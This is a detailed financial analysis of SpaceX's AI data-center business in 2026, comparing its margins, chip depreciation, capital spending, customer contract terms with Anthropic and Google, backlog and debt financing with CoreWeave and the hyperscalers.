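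| SpaceX, whole segment | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion | 5.7% |
| CoreWeave (estimated) | $3.66 billion | about $0.14 billion | about 4% |

SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion is not comparable to CoreWeave's net loss. It was $1.6 billion more than SpaceX's operating income, so at least that much came from outside its operations, such as from investment income or tax effects. Most of the operating income came from Starlink.

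If SpaceX's profit margin is 40% or more, price could account for most of the gap with CoreWeave, which sells the same kind of product and barely breaks even before interest. SpaceX's revenue per gigawatt of June capacity was at least 50% higher than CoreWeave's. With 50% more revenue and the same costs, CoreWeave would have had revenue of $5.5 billion and profit before interest of about $2.0 billion, a margin of 36%. After the adjustment for how the two companies count gigawatts, SpaceX's revenue per gigawatt could be as little as 18% higher, but 18% more revenue at the same costs would still raise CoreWeave's margin to about 18%. CoreWeave also pays landlords for much of its data center space, while SpaceX controls its main sites.

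Most of the cost of a data center is fixed once the chips are running, so a fall in rents comes almost entirely out of profit. With a margin of 45%, SpaceX would make no profit on rented computing if its prices fell by 45%. Its revenue per gigawatt would still be close to CoreWeave's current level.

### How long do the chips last?

Depreciation is probably the largest cost of renting out chips, and it depends on how long the owner assumes they will last. Assuming a longer life lowers the annual charge and raises reported profit without changing the cash coming in.

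The GPU from the payback example costs $58,000, including its share of the building and equipment, and $629 a month to run. For simplicity, this calculation assumes the owner writes off the building and equipment over the same period as the GPU, although a building lasts longer than a chip. Depreciation is $1,208 a month over four years, $967 over five or $806 over six. The table shows the monthly profit at three rents.

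| Monthly rent | Four years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,364 (Google) | $6,527 (78%) | $6,768 (81%) | $6,929 (83%) |
| $3,846 (Anthropic, June terms) | $2,009 (52%) | $2,250 (59%) | $2,411 (63%) |
| $1,630 (near CoreWeave's average) | −$207 (−13%) | $34 (2%) | $195 (12%) |

The lowest rent is what a 2-kilowatt GPU would earn at CoreWeave's revenue of $9.8 billion per gigawatt. CoreWeave's actual average revenue per GPU is probably somewhat higher, because its power figure may include cooling.

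The choice of useful life hardly matters at Google's price, but at the lowest rent it determines whether the owner reports a profit or a loss. Total depreciation is $58,000 in every case, so an owner that chooses four years instead of six reports lower profit in the first four years and higher profit in the fifth and sixth, if the chip is still earning. If the owner chooses six years and the chip becomes worthless after four, it has to write off the remaining $19,333 at once, which is the total amount by which it overstated its profits in the first four years.

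SpaceX's segment is sensitive to the choice of equipment life because its overall margin is thin. Depreciating $10 billion of equipment costs $625 million a quarter over four years, $500 million over five and $417 million over six. Moving $35 billion of equipment from a five-year life to a four-year life would add about $438 million to quarterly costs and eliminate the segment's third-quarter operating income. SpaceX had roughly $35 billion of AI equipment in September, even on the lowest estimate of its cost per gigawatt.

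In their accounts for 2025, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave generally spread the cost of servers over six years. Amazon had also used six years, but at the start of 2025 it shortened the period to five for some servers because AI technology was changing faster.

SpaceX's depreciation suggests a life of about five years too. In the second quarter, the AI segment's capacity averaged 1.2 gigawatts and its depreciation was $1.89 billion, or $7.6 billion a year. At $29 billion per gigawatt, that capacity cost about $35 billion, which implies an average life of 4.6 years. The lowest and highest cost estimates give 3.6 and 5.5 years. The segment's depreciation also covers assets unrelated to computing, such as those of X, so the life of the AI equipment is probably a little longer than this method suggests.

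### Are six years too many?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming such long lives. Nvidia now releases new chips much more often than every six years, and each generation does more work for the same electricity. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

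CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that older chips were still in demand. He said customers had booked all of CoreWeave's A100s, a model Nvidia introduced in 2020, and that when one contract for newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at about 95% of the original price. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is some evidence for this view, because Anthropic probably rents about 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus even though two newer models are available. But those chips were only about two years old when the contract began, so they are weak evidence of demand in a chip's fifth or sixth year.

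A shortage also makes the useful life of old chips look longer than it is. When customers can't get new GPUs, they will pay high rents for old ones. Once new ones are plentiful, the rent on an old chip can fall steeply even though it works as well as before.

Burry's critics are right that an old chip can remain worth running for a long time, but that alone doesn't justify depreciating it over six years. The owner of the GPU in the example would keep running it as long as it earned more than its running costs, which are about $0.86 an hour, or 92% less than Google pays. Suppose the rent fell to $1.50 an hour in the fifth year. The chip would bring in $1,095 a month, or $466 after running costs, but the owner would still record $806 in depreciation and report a loss of $340.

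A fixed electricity supply can also shorten a chip's useful life, because the owner may replace chips that still make money with new ones that would make more from the same power. SpaceX has less reason to do this if Musk succeeds in building more power and cooling than the company's GPUs can use. Five years seems a fair assumption for the useful life of chips bought in 2026. SpaceX would still make a profit on rentals under that assumption, since it already seems to use about that life. CoreWeave's small profit before interest would probably disappear. In the example, shortening the life from six years to five lowers the margin at CoreWeave's average rent by about ten percentage points, and its actual margin is only about 4%.

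### How much are they spending for each dollar of revenue?

SpaceX's AI segment spent $16.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, or $2.18 for each dollar of revenue. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion across the whole company in the same months. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Revenue used for comparison | Spending per dollar of revenue |
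|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2026 forecast | $37–39 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion | $2.80–3.00 |
| SpaceX's AI segment, third quarter | $16.4 billion | $7.56 billion | $2.18 |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | $220 billion | $184 billion (AWS run rate) | $1.20 |
| Microsoft, third quarter | $45.2 billion | $63.9 billion (Microsoft Cloud) | $0.71 |

The ratios for Amazon and Microsoft are approximate. Amazon's plan includes warehouses and other things that AWS doesn't use, so $1.20 overstates its cloud spending. Microsoft's ratio would be $1.36 if it counted only Azure's revenue. Even so, both companies spend less per dollar of revenue than SpaceX and CoreWeave do, because they have large, older businesses that still bring in money.

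SpaceX's ratio of AI capital expenditure to AI revenue has fallen quickly. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, the AI segment spent $7.72 billion in the first quarter, more than nine times its revenue. The ratio was about six in the second quarter and 2.18 in the third. The decline will probably slow, because SpaceX is about to spend much more. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Johnsen expects capital expenditure for the whole company to rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth. If AI receives 84% of that, as it did in the third quarter, the segment will spend $29 billion to $34 billion. Its revenue would have to reach about $14 billion or $15 billion to keep the ratio at 2.18.

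That guidance brings SpaceX's planned spending for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion analysts expected before the third-quarter results. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found in August that analysts had already sharply raised their estimates of SpaceX's earnings and capital expenditure. Gerut cited a forecast of $197.4 billion for 2028.

SpaceX's AI spending will reduce its profit in later quarters as the equipment depreciates. Live in the Future calculated that the $23.5 billion SpaceX spent on AI in the first half of 2026 would add $4.7 billion a year to its costs over a five-year life. Including the third quarter's spending raises this to $8.0 billion a year, or $2.0 billion a quarter. Some of that depreciation is not yet in the accounts, because it starts only when equipment is ready for use. The fourth quarter's spending would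 add another $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion a quarter, more than three times the segment's current operating income. Google's fee of $2.76 billion a quarter would cover that increase, but not the increase plus all the depreciation still to come from earlier spending.

The AI segment's results look worse in cash terms than in operating income. PitchBook put the segment's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, at minus $14 billion for 2025. Subtracting capital expenditure from adjusted EBITDA gives almost the same figure for that year. By this method, the segment spent about $11 billion more than it brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and about $34 billion more over the first nine months.

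### Growth or overbuilding?

A growing company has to spend ahead of its revenue because it buys chips before anyone can rent them. The accounts of a company that is building too much look the same at first. Suppose two firms each earn $200 million in a quarter and spend $400 million on new data centers, but one has signed customers for all the new space and the other has signed none. Their revenue, profit and spending are identical until the buildings open. Then the first firm's revenue rises, while the second has to cut its prices or leave chips idle, and starts recording depreciation either way.

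The best early sign of overbuilding would be falling revenue per gigawatt as capacity grows. At SpaceX it has risen so far, as the company found a customer for its idle chips and that customer then wanted more. The AI segment's annualized revenue per gigawatt of average capacity was about $3.6 billion in the first quarter, $8.5 billion in the second and $19.5 billion in the third.

The fourth quarter is unlikely to reverse this. If SpaceX reaches 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of December, it will need $10 billion to $11.5 billion in revenue that quarter to keep earning $19.5 billion per gigawatt. Google's full fee alone would raise the segment's third-quarter revenue to $10.3 billion, and Anthropic's payments are still rising.

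The outlook for the industry as a whole is more worrying. The research firm Gartner estimates, according to EconoTimes, that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but can expect at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue. Some of the equipment will keep earning after 2030, which would close part of the $4.9 trillion gap, but most chips bought before 2026 will have reached the end of their assumed lives by then. Gartner also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. Even a seller with full data centers can suffer from other companies' overbuilding, because spare capacity elsewhere would lower the rent it can charge when its contracts come up for renewal.

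Musk's plans for 2027 would be a much harder test than the fourth quarter. At $19.5 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would have to bring in $195 billion a year. That is more than six times the segment's current annual run rate and slightly more than AWS's total annual revenue now.

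## How long is the revenue secured?

SpaceX's two largest computing contracts run into 2029, but either side may end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Google could leave by the end of March 2027 and Anthropic by the end of May, so at the start of the fourth quarter of 2026, SpaceX could count on only six more months of payments from Google and eight from Anthropic.

### What did Anthropic agree to?

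The published terms changed twice between May and October. In the May version of SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The final prospectus, in June, added that neither party could give notice in the first three months.

Anthropic's October registration statement described a much larger arrangement under more than one agreement. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' accounts and worked out the earliest exit dates.

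| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total over the full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| First possible notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

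Anthropic did not say in which month the new terms end. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's payments would reach a total of $120.5 billion sometime between late July and early December 2029. If the contracts still end in May, Anthropic will spend at least $5.8 billion less than that.

The October terms give SpaceX more security than the June terms, under which Anthropic could already have left. The October terms also raise the amount at stake to about $37 billion a year.

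How much of the $120.5 billion is firm depends on two things Anthropic has not published: its fees for October and November, and how the $3.1 billion divides between the agreements. A low estimate assumes that Anthropic pays Customer B's third-quarter average in October and November, and that nearly all of its capacity falls under the agreement it can leave in early April:

2 × $1.68 billion + 4 × $3.1 billion ≈ $15.8 billion.

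A high estimate assumes the full fee from October 1, with nearly everything under the agreement that lasts through May:

8 × $3.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

So between 13% and 21% of the headline total was firm at the start of October.

### Google and an unnamed customer

Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from the beginning of 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Only the first six months of fees, about $5.5 billion, are therefore secured.

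Google also had an earlier right to terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by September 30, with a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Google does not seem to have used it, since Kowalski reported on November 28 that Google was already paying the full fee. Musk now says that Google wants more capacity. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Google could want more chips this winter and still leave once it has built enough of its own.

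SpaceX has another contract worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October, or about $1.12 billion a month. It may be the deal that Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, described at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. He said SpaceX had just closed another hosting deal for $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). The monthly amounts are almost the same, but the start dates differ.

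Johnsen did not name the buyer. The News International counted it as a new customer and mentioned speculation that it was OpenAI, but it could also be Anthropic buying more. The contract runs for six months from October, to the end of March 2027, the same month that one of Anthropic's non-cancelable periods ends. The totals would also fit Anthropic. In late September, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn put Anthropic's deal with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion. SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years, which at $1.11 billion a month comes to $40 billion. Adding the $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion from the June terms gives a range that includes $84.5 billion. This could be coincidence, but adding the $1.11 billion to Anthropic's $3.1 billion may count the same money twice.

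### Why do these contracts add so little to backlog?

Under US accounting rules, a contract lasts only as long as both sides are bound by it. If a customer can leave without a substantial penalty, backlog excludes revenue from after the earliest date it could leave, even if everyone expects the customer to stay.

Suppose a customer agrees to pay $100 million a month for three years but can cancel with 90 days' notice after six months. At signing, the seller has a backlog of nine months, or $900 million, although the contract's face value is $3.6 billion. A year later, the customer is still paying, but the backlog is down to the $300 million due during a notice period. If the customer couldn't cancel, the backlog would have been $3.6 billion at signing and $2.4 billion a year later.

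SpaceX's accounts show the same effect. On the terms published in June, the Anthropic and Google contracts had a combined face value of about $75 billion. SpaceX announced $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" for all its cloud agreements, less than a fifth of that. Most of the $14.1 billion can be traced to what the two customers would have paid by their exit dates, about $6.5 billion from Anthropic through October and $5.5 billion from Google through March.

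CoreWeave mostly sells under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. CoreWeave still has to deliver working capacity, and a late data center can delay the payments or let the customer cancel. Once the chips are running, the customer has to keep paying the agreed price until the contract ends, even if chip rents fall or its own product sells badly.

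### How do the backlogs compare?

Microsoft has a backlog of $677 billion, AWS has $578 billion (as 鲍 reported from Amazon's earnings call), and CoreWeave has $132.5 billion. The table divides each backlog by annualized third-quarter revenue. For SpaceX, the table uses the estimated firm part of the Anthropic and Google contracts at the start of October, because the company's last backlog total, $47.5 billion in June, also covers rockets and satellites.

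| Seller | Backlog | Annualized revenue | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | $14.6 billion | 9.1 |
| AWS | $578 billion | $184 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $256 billion (Microsoft Cloud) | 2.6 |
| SpaceX, Anthropic and Google only (estimated) | $21–30 billion | $21–23 billion (rented computing) | 0.9–1.4 |

CoreWeave's backlog will last less than nine years, because much of it is for data centers that have yet to open, and its revenue will rise once they do. SpaceX's fees also rise in December, and at the new rate the firm amount covers only five to seven months.

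The figures for the other two hyperscalers are older. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion for November 2025, and Google Cloud reported $240 billion for the end of that year. Both backlogs have probably changed a lot since then, but each was already far larger than any SpaceX could report under its present contracts.

The larger backlogs are firmer than SpaceX's, but they also depend on a few AI developers. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic accounts for 19% of the AWS backlog if that backlog includes the full $110.0 billion, though Jassy called the backlog diversified.

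OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft attributed about 45% of its commercial backlog to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which would be more than half of the backlog Oracle reported that November.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less future spending than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, compared with at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases.

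The $475 billion includes money that Anthropic could decide not to spend. Kahn put Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion or more. Subtracting the $276.2 billion for the first three leaves $113.7 billion for SpaceX, close to $120.5 billion minus the roughly $6.5 billion that Customer B had paid by September. Anthropic therefore seems to count almost the whole SpaceX contract as a commitment, while SpaceX can treat only about a fifth or less as firm.

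Take-or-pay contracts protect a seller best when the customer can pay but would rather spend the money elsewhere. They give much less protection if the customer runs short of cash, because the seller then has to renegotiate or go to court. A collapse in demand for AI models would hurt CoreWeave and AWS as well as SpaceX, but if GPU rents fell while AI developers remained healthy, SpaceX would be hurt much sooner than the other two.

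### Will SpaceX reach a $100 billion run rate?

Johnsen's target of a $100 billion run rate in December requires about $8.3 billion in revenue that month. The table adds the known contract fees to the company's other revenue, held at the third-quarter rate.

| Source | Monthly revenue from December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.10 billion |
| Google | $0.92 billion |
| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion |
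| **Named computing contracts** | **$4.17 billion** |
| Starlink, rockets, Cursor, advertising and everything else | about $3.0 billion |
| **Total** | **about $7.2 billion** |

That is a run rate of about $86 billion. The named contracts alone come to $12.5 billion a quarter, more than twice what rented computing probably brought in from July to September. January to March will be the first quarter to include the full $12.5 billion, because Anthropic's capacity was still growing in October and November.

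Whether SpaceX reaches the $100 billion run rate depends on the unnamed contract. If its $1.11 billion a month is separate from Anthropic's fee, the run rate rises to about $99 billion, and a full month of Cursor's sales would take it past the target. The News International reported that Johnsen was more confident about the $100 billion after signing the contract. If the $1.11 billion is already part of Anthropic's $3.1 billion, SpaceX needs about $1.2 billion more a month from Starlink, Cursor and its smaller computing customers, which would be a lot to add in one quarter. The forecast also depends on SpaceX delivering Anthropic's remaining capacity on time. If the capacity arrives in late December, that month's revenue will fall short even though the contract is unchanged.

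SpaceX could reach a $100 billion run rate in December and still earn less than that in 2027. About $48 billion of the run rate comes from Anthropic and Google. If both left on the earliest possible dates, they would pay only $12 billion to $18 billion in 2027, and SpaceX would need new customers to make up the difference. SpaceX advises investors not to rely unduly on its forward-looking statements, which include the expected run rate.

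On November 6, Musk said that SpaceX's annual run rate would probably exceed $500 billion in December 2027, and put the chance of $1 trillion at about 2% (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk says SpaceX annual recurring revenue likely to top US$500 billion*). A $500 billion run rate is nearly $42 billion a month. To reach that from $7.2 billion, SpaceX would need the equivalent of 11 more contracts the size of Anthropic's within a year.

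### Could SpaceX replace Anthropic?

SpaceX argued in June that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus, since companies must file contracts on which their business is "substantially dependent". In its reply, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that a contract either party could end on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

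The second point may be a correct reading of the rule, but it is odd economically. Anthropic's right to leave makes the contract less reliable, but SpaceX's revenue depends on it just as much. If Anthropic left in December, SpaceX's named computing contracts would fall from $4.17 billion a month to $1.07 billion.

"The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote on X in late May. In a later post, reported in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said that SpaceX might need the computing back, and that the deal could end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. This fits SpaceX's position at the time, since it was training Grok-5 and had reason to expect rents to rise. A seller that expects higher rents doesn't want to fix its price until 2029.

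But the same clause lets Anthropic leave when rents fall. Anthropic is most likely to leave when it can get the same computing for less elsewhere, and by then SpaceX's other potential customers can too. In a shortage, SpaceX could find another customer, but Anthropic would have little reason to leave. Once the initial period ends, the contract therefore works much like one whose price follows the market after a delay of about three months.

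If rents halved by June 2027, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut its fee to $1.55 billion a month. SpaceX would then collect $37 billion over the 24 months to May 2029, instead of the $74 billion that a take-or-pay contract would have guaranteed. It could also lose money on the capacity, because a fall of about 45% would probably eliminate its profit on rented computing. If rents instead rose by half, SpaceX could demand $4.65 billion a month. So far, rents have moved in SpaceX's favor.

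The argument for redeployment is also weaker than it was in June, because Anthropic's fee is now two and a half times as large. At $37 billion a year, the fee is about two and a half times CoreWeave's annualized revenue from all its customers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI might be able to take over that much capacity, but few others could. SpaceX might have to divide it among many customers, which would take time and leave chips idle, and offering so much at once would push rents down. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok instead, but that would not replace the rent. Subscriptions and data licensing brought in about $0.6 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic is due to pay $9.3 billion a quarter.

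Anthropic has given investors good reason to expect it to leave SpaceX eventually. In its amended registration statement, Anthropic named costly short-term computing as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss for the third quarter. It intends to replace that computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, though it labeled this an assumption. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic is also planning its own data centers.

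Anthropic would struggle to leave SpaceX as early as April, however. About $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or can be canceled. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that in the twelve months to September 2027, so most of this capacity will probably arrive later. Its firmer long-term commitments come to about $45.8 billion over the same period. If Anthropic dropped SpaceX in the spring, it would lose capacity that costs $37 billion a year while its own sales were still growing quickly and most of the replacements weren't ready.

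Lack of money is unlikely to force Anthropic out that soon either. It had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), enough to pay SpaceX's full fee for three and a half years if it spent the cash on nothing else. Anthropic will most likely stay through most of 2027 and use its right to leave to bargain over the price. The risk to SpaceX grows from late 2027, when Anthropic's other suppliers should have more capacity ready and Musk plans to have several times as much of his own to rent out.

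## Who pays for the building, and can they go on paying?

Investors and lenders pay for most of SpaceX's AI data centers, because its AI business does not yet bring in enough cash to fund its own growth. In 2026 SpaceX raised about $86 billion by selling shares and $25 billion by selling bonds, and investors put up another $44 billion for chips that SpaceX will lease. The total is about $155 billion, compared with just under $12 billion in AI segment revenue over the twelve months to September.

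Only part of the $155 billion is new money for building. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs* reports that SpaceX took out a large short-term loan to replace the expensive debts of X and xAI. Much of the bond money probably repaid that loan.

SpaceX reportedly has $51.3 billion in cash and equivalents. At the spending it plans for the fourth quarter, that would last about four months if no other money came in. With the whole company's adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion a quarter, it would last five or six months, before interest and tax. SpaceX is in no danger of running out of cash this winter, but it can't keep building at this pace without raising more.

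Starlink cannot fill the gap. The division that includes it earned $2.37 billion in operating income in the third quarter, equal to 6% to 7% of the planned fourth-quarter spending. Starlink helps the AI business mainly by making lenders more willing to lend. In June the three big credit rating agencies rated SpaceX "investment grade", which means they consider a default unlikely. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Moody's named Starlink as SpaceX's main source of cash and said the AI buildout was holding the rating down.

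SpaceX relied on those ratings to sell its $25 billion of bonds. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* lists five sets of notes, from those due in 2031, which pay 5.35%, to those due in 2056, which pay 6.65%. The interest comes to about $1.46 billion a year.

Forecasters expect SpaceX to borrow far more. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that S&P, the most cautious of the three agencies, expected in June that the company would spend more cash than it brings in until 2030. S&P forecast SpaceX's borrowings at $132 billion in 2028, up from almost nothing, after adjusting for cash and leases. Gerut cited a newer forecast of $350 billion in 2029. At 6% interest, $350 billion would cost $21 billion a year, more than twice what the Starlink division now earns.

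### The $44 billion chip lease

On October 25, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs". He named no lenders and gave no interest rate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). The $40 billion was the total principal in the lease that SpaceX had disclosed in October, and SpaceX is not the direct borrower. The deal had grown by November 20, when Reuters reported that the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs had priced about $44 billion of notes (*Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*, 2026).

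财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Saturn Funding Trust, which Apollo manages, borrows money to buy Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. It then leases them to SpaceX for about five years, starting when they arrive in the first half of 2027, and uses SpaceX's quarterly rent to repay its lenders. The leases have a "hell-or-high-water" clause, so SpaceX must pay even if the chips fail or no customer wants them. The rating agency KBRA said the rent is meant to repay the whole debt, which means the lenders don't need the chips to be worth anything when the leases end.

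This structure keeps the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet, which helps protect its credit rating. The benefit may be smaller than it sounds, because US accounting rules generally require companies to record a long lease as a liability once the lease begins.

SpaceX is borrowing at high rates for an investment-grade company. The largest part of the debt, $25.2 billion, yields 8.259%, while the average US investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95% that day. A smaller part, due in 2031, yields 7.666%. That is 2.3 percentage points more than the 5.35% SpaceX pays on its ordinary bonds from June, which are due the same year, even though the new notes are backed by chips. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) found a similar gap by comparing the most expensive part of each deal. Some of the increase may reflect a general rise in interest rates.

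Davis Hebert, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, gave the Chinese news service Cailian Press another reason. SpaceX's June bonds had fallen sharply after the sale, and clients who lost money on them were wary of a second deal. Lenders also find it hard to judge how long chips will last and what they will sell for. During the talks, some reportedly tried to stop SpaceX from sending the chips into space, where lenders could not repossess them.

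Investors wanted more of the notes than were first offered, but that seems to have made the deal larger rather than much cheaper. In October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) had reported an expected rate of about 8.3% for the lowest-rated part.

If SpaceX repays $40 billion to $44 billion over five years in equal quarterly payments at 8% interest, its fixed rent will be $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion a quarter. That equals or slightly exceeds the Starlink division's operating income. Google's fee of $2.76 billion a quarter would just cover the rent, but Google can leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX has to keep paying for five years.

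Fortune (2026) reported that an xAI subsidiary had earlier signed three chip leases with the investment firm Valor, worth close to $20 billion in total, and that SpaceX guarantees the payments.

### How do Amazon and CoreWeave pay?

*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) placed SpaceX between mature technology giants such as Google and start-ups such as OpenAI. The giants can pay for much of their construction from other sales, but doing so now leaves even them short of cash. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter and also burned through more cash. Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading after its results, and Alphabet's also fell sharply.

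Amazon's shortfall is mostly a choice, because it raised its capital spending from $128 billion in 2025 to a planned $220 billion in 2026, and cutting that plan by about a fifth would roughly close the gap. SpaceX's AI segment would have had to cut its third-quarter spending by more than two thirds to close its own gap. Amazon also earned $20.7 billion in net income that quarter, so it can borrow cheaply to cover the shortfall.

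The large companies do borrow heavily. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) cited JPMorgan analysts who called data center debt the largest single driver of near-record bond sales early in the year. According to 财联社, Barclays expects the bond market to have trouble absorbing so much ordinary debt from the hyperscalers, and expects more of the borrowing to shift to shorter-term loans secured by chips and data centers. SpaceX may therefore soon have to compete with Amazon and Google for the kind of lender that financed its chips.

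CoreWeave's finances are much tighter. It had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest over the quarter, according to Dina. Its operating income was $207 million, about a quarter of that interest. If the interest rate on all its debt rose by one percentage point, it would pay another $117 million a quarter, over half of that operating income.

CoreWeave therefore relies on several sources of money. In the third quarter it raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, and took out a $2.6 billion loan. It also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. It expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. This money is cheap, but CoreWeave has to provide computing in return later, and it will receive less new cash when it does.

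It has mostly given up unsecured borrowing by the parent company, where the lender has no claim on particular chips or contracts. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that it would issue no more of this debt through 2027 "at current yields".

### The same data center with two borrowers

The effect of interest is easiest to see in a single building. Suppose two companies each borrow $2.9 billion to build an identical 100-megawatt data center, at the $29 billion per gigawatt used earlier for SpaceX. Each earns $1.2 billion a year from it, which is close to the low estimate of what SpaceX earns per gigawatt from renting out computing. Running costs are $380 million a year, and depreciation over five years is $580 million. Operating income is the same for both:

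$1,200 million − $380 million − $580 million = $240 million.

The strong borrower pays 6% interest, about the average for investment-grade bonds in November, and the weak one pays 12%. Both repay the loan over five years in equal yearly payments. The middle column uses the yield on the largest part of SpaceX's chip debt.

| | 6% | 8.26% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $174 million | $240 million | $348 million |
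| First-year profit before tax | $66 million | about zero | −$108 million |
| Yearly loan payment | $688 million | $731 million | $804 million |
| Cash left each year | $132 million | $89 million | $16 million |
| Fall in revenue that would use up this cash | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The weak borrower reports a loss on a building that makes money for the strong one. The weak borrower can still repay its loan if everything goes to plan, but it could fall short if the building opens even slightly late or the customer negotiates a slightly lower price.

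The 12% is realistic. xAI was paying roughly that on fixed-rate notes it sold in 2025, before SpaceX owned it, and Fortune found secured notes at 12.5% in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX's bridge loan cut the interest cost in half, The Next Web reported, although the Colossus data centers were the same as before.

Interest matters much less when rents are high. At the price in Anthropic's June contract, this building would bring in $2.5 billion a year, and the weak borrower would make a first-year profit of about $1.2 billion. At CoreWeave's average revenue per gigawatt, it would bring in only $980 million. That would leave $600 million after running costs, too little for even the strong borrower to repay the loan in five years. Cheaper borrowing gives SpaceX a useful advantage over CoreWeave, but it would not make up for rents falling by half.

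### Have lenders shut out the neoclouds?

Musk said in his October post that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, with only a few surviving, and said SpaceX would not buy any.

He had commercial reasons to say so, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers, chips and loans, and investors had not yet bought the notes for its own chips. His claim that lenders should trust only companies with other income also promoted SpaceX. He had been commenting on CoreWeave's high-yield bonds in the same weeks (杨, 2026, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*).

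CoreWeave's experience supports part of the claim. In November it was discussing a new loan at 7% to 7.5%. Dina described that as about half the yield on its junk bonds, which must therefore have been around 14% or 15%. At that rate, the weak borrower in the example would run out of cash. But investors may still have been willing to lend to CoreWeave without security, since Agrawal reported only that the company didn't intend to borrow at those yields.

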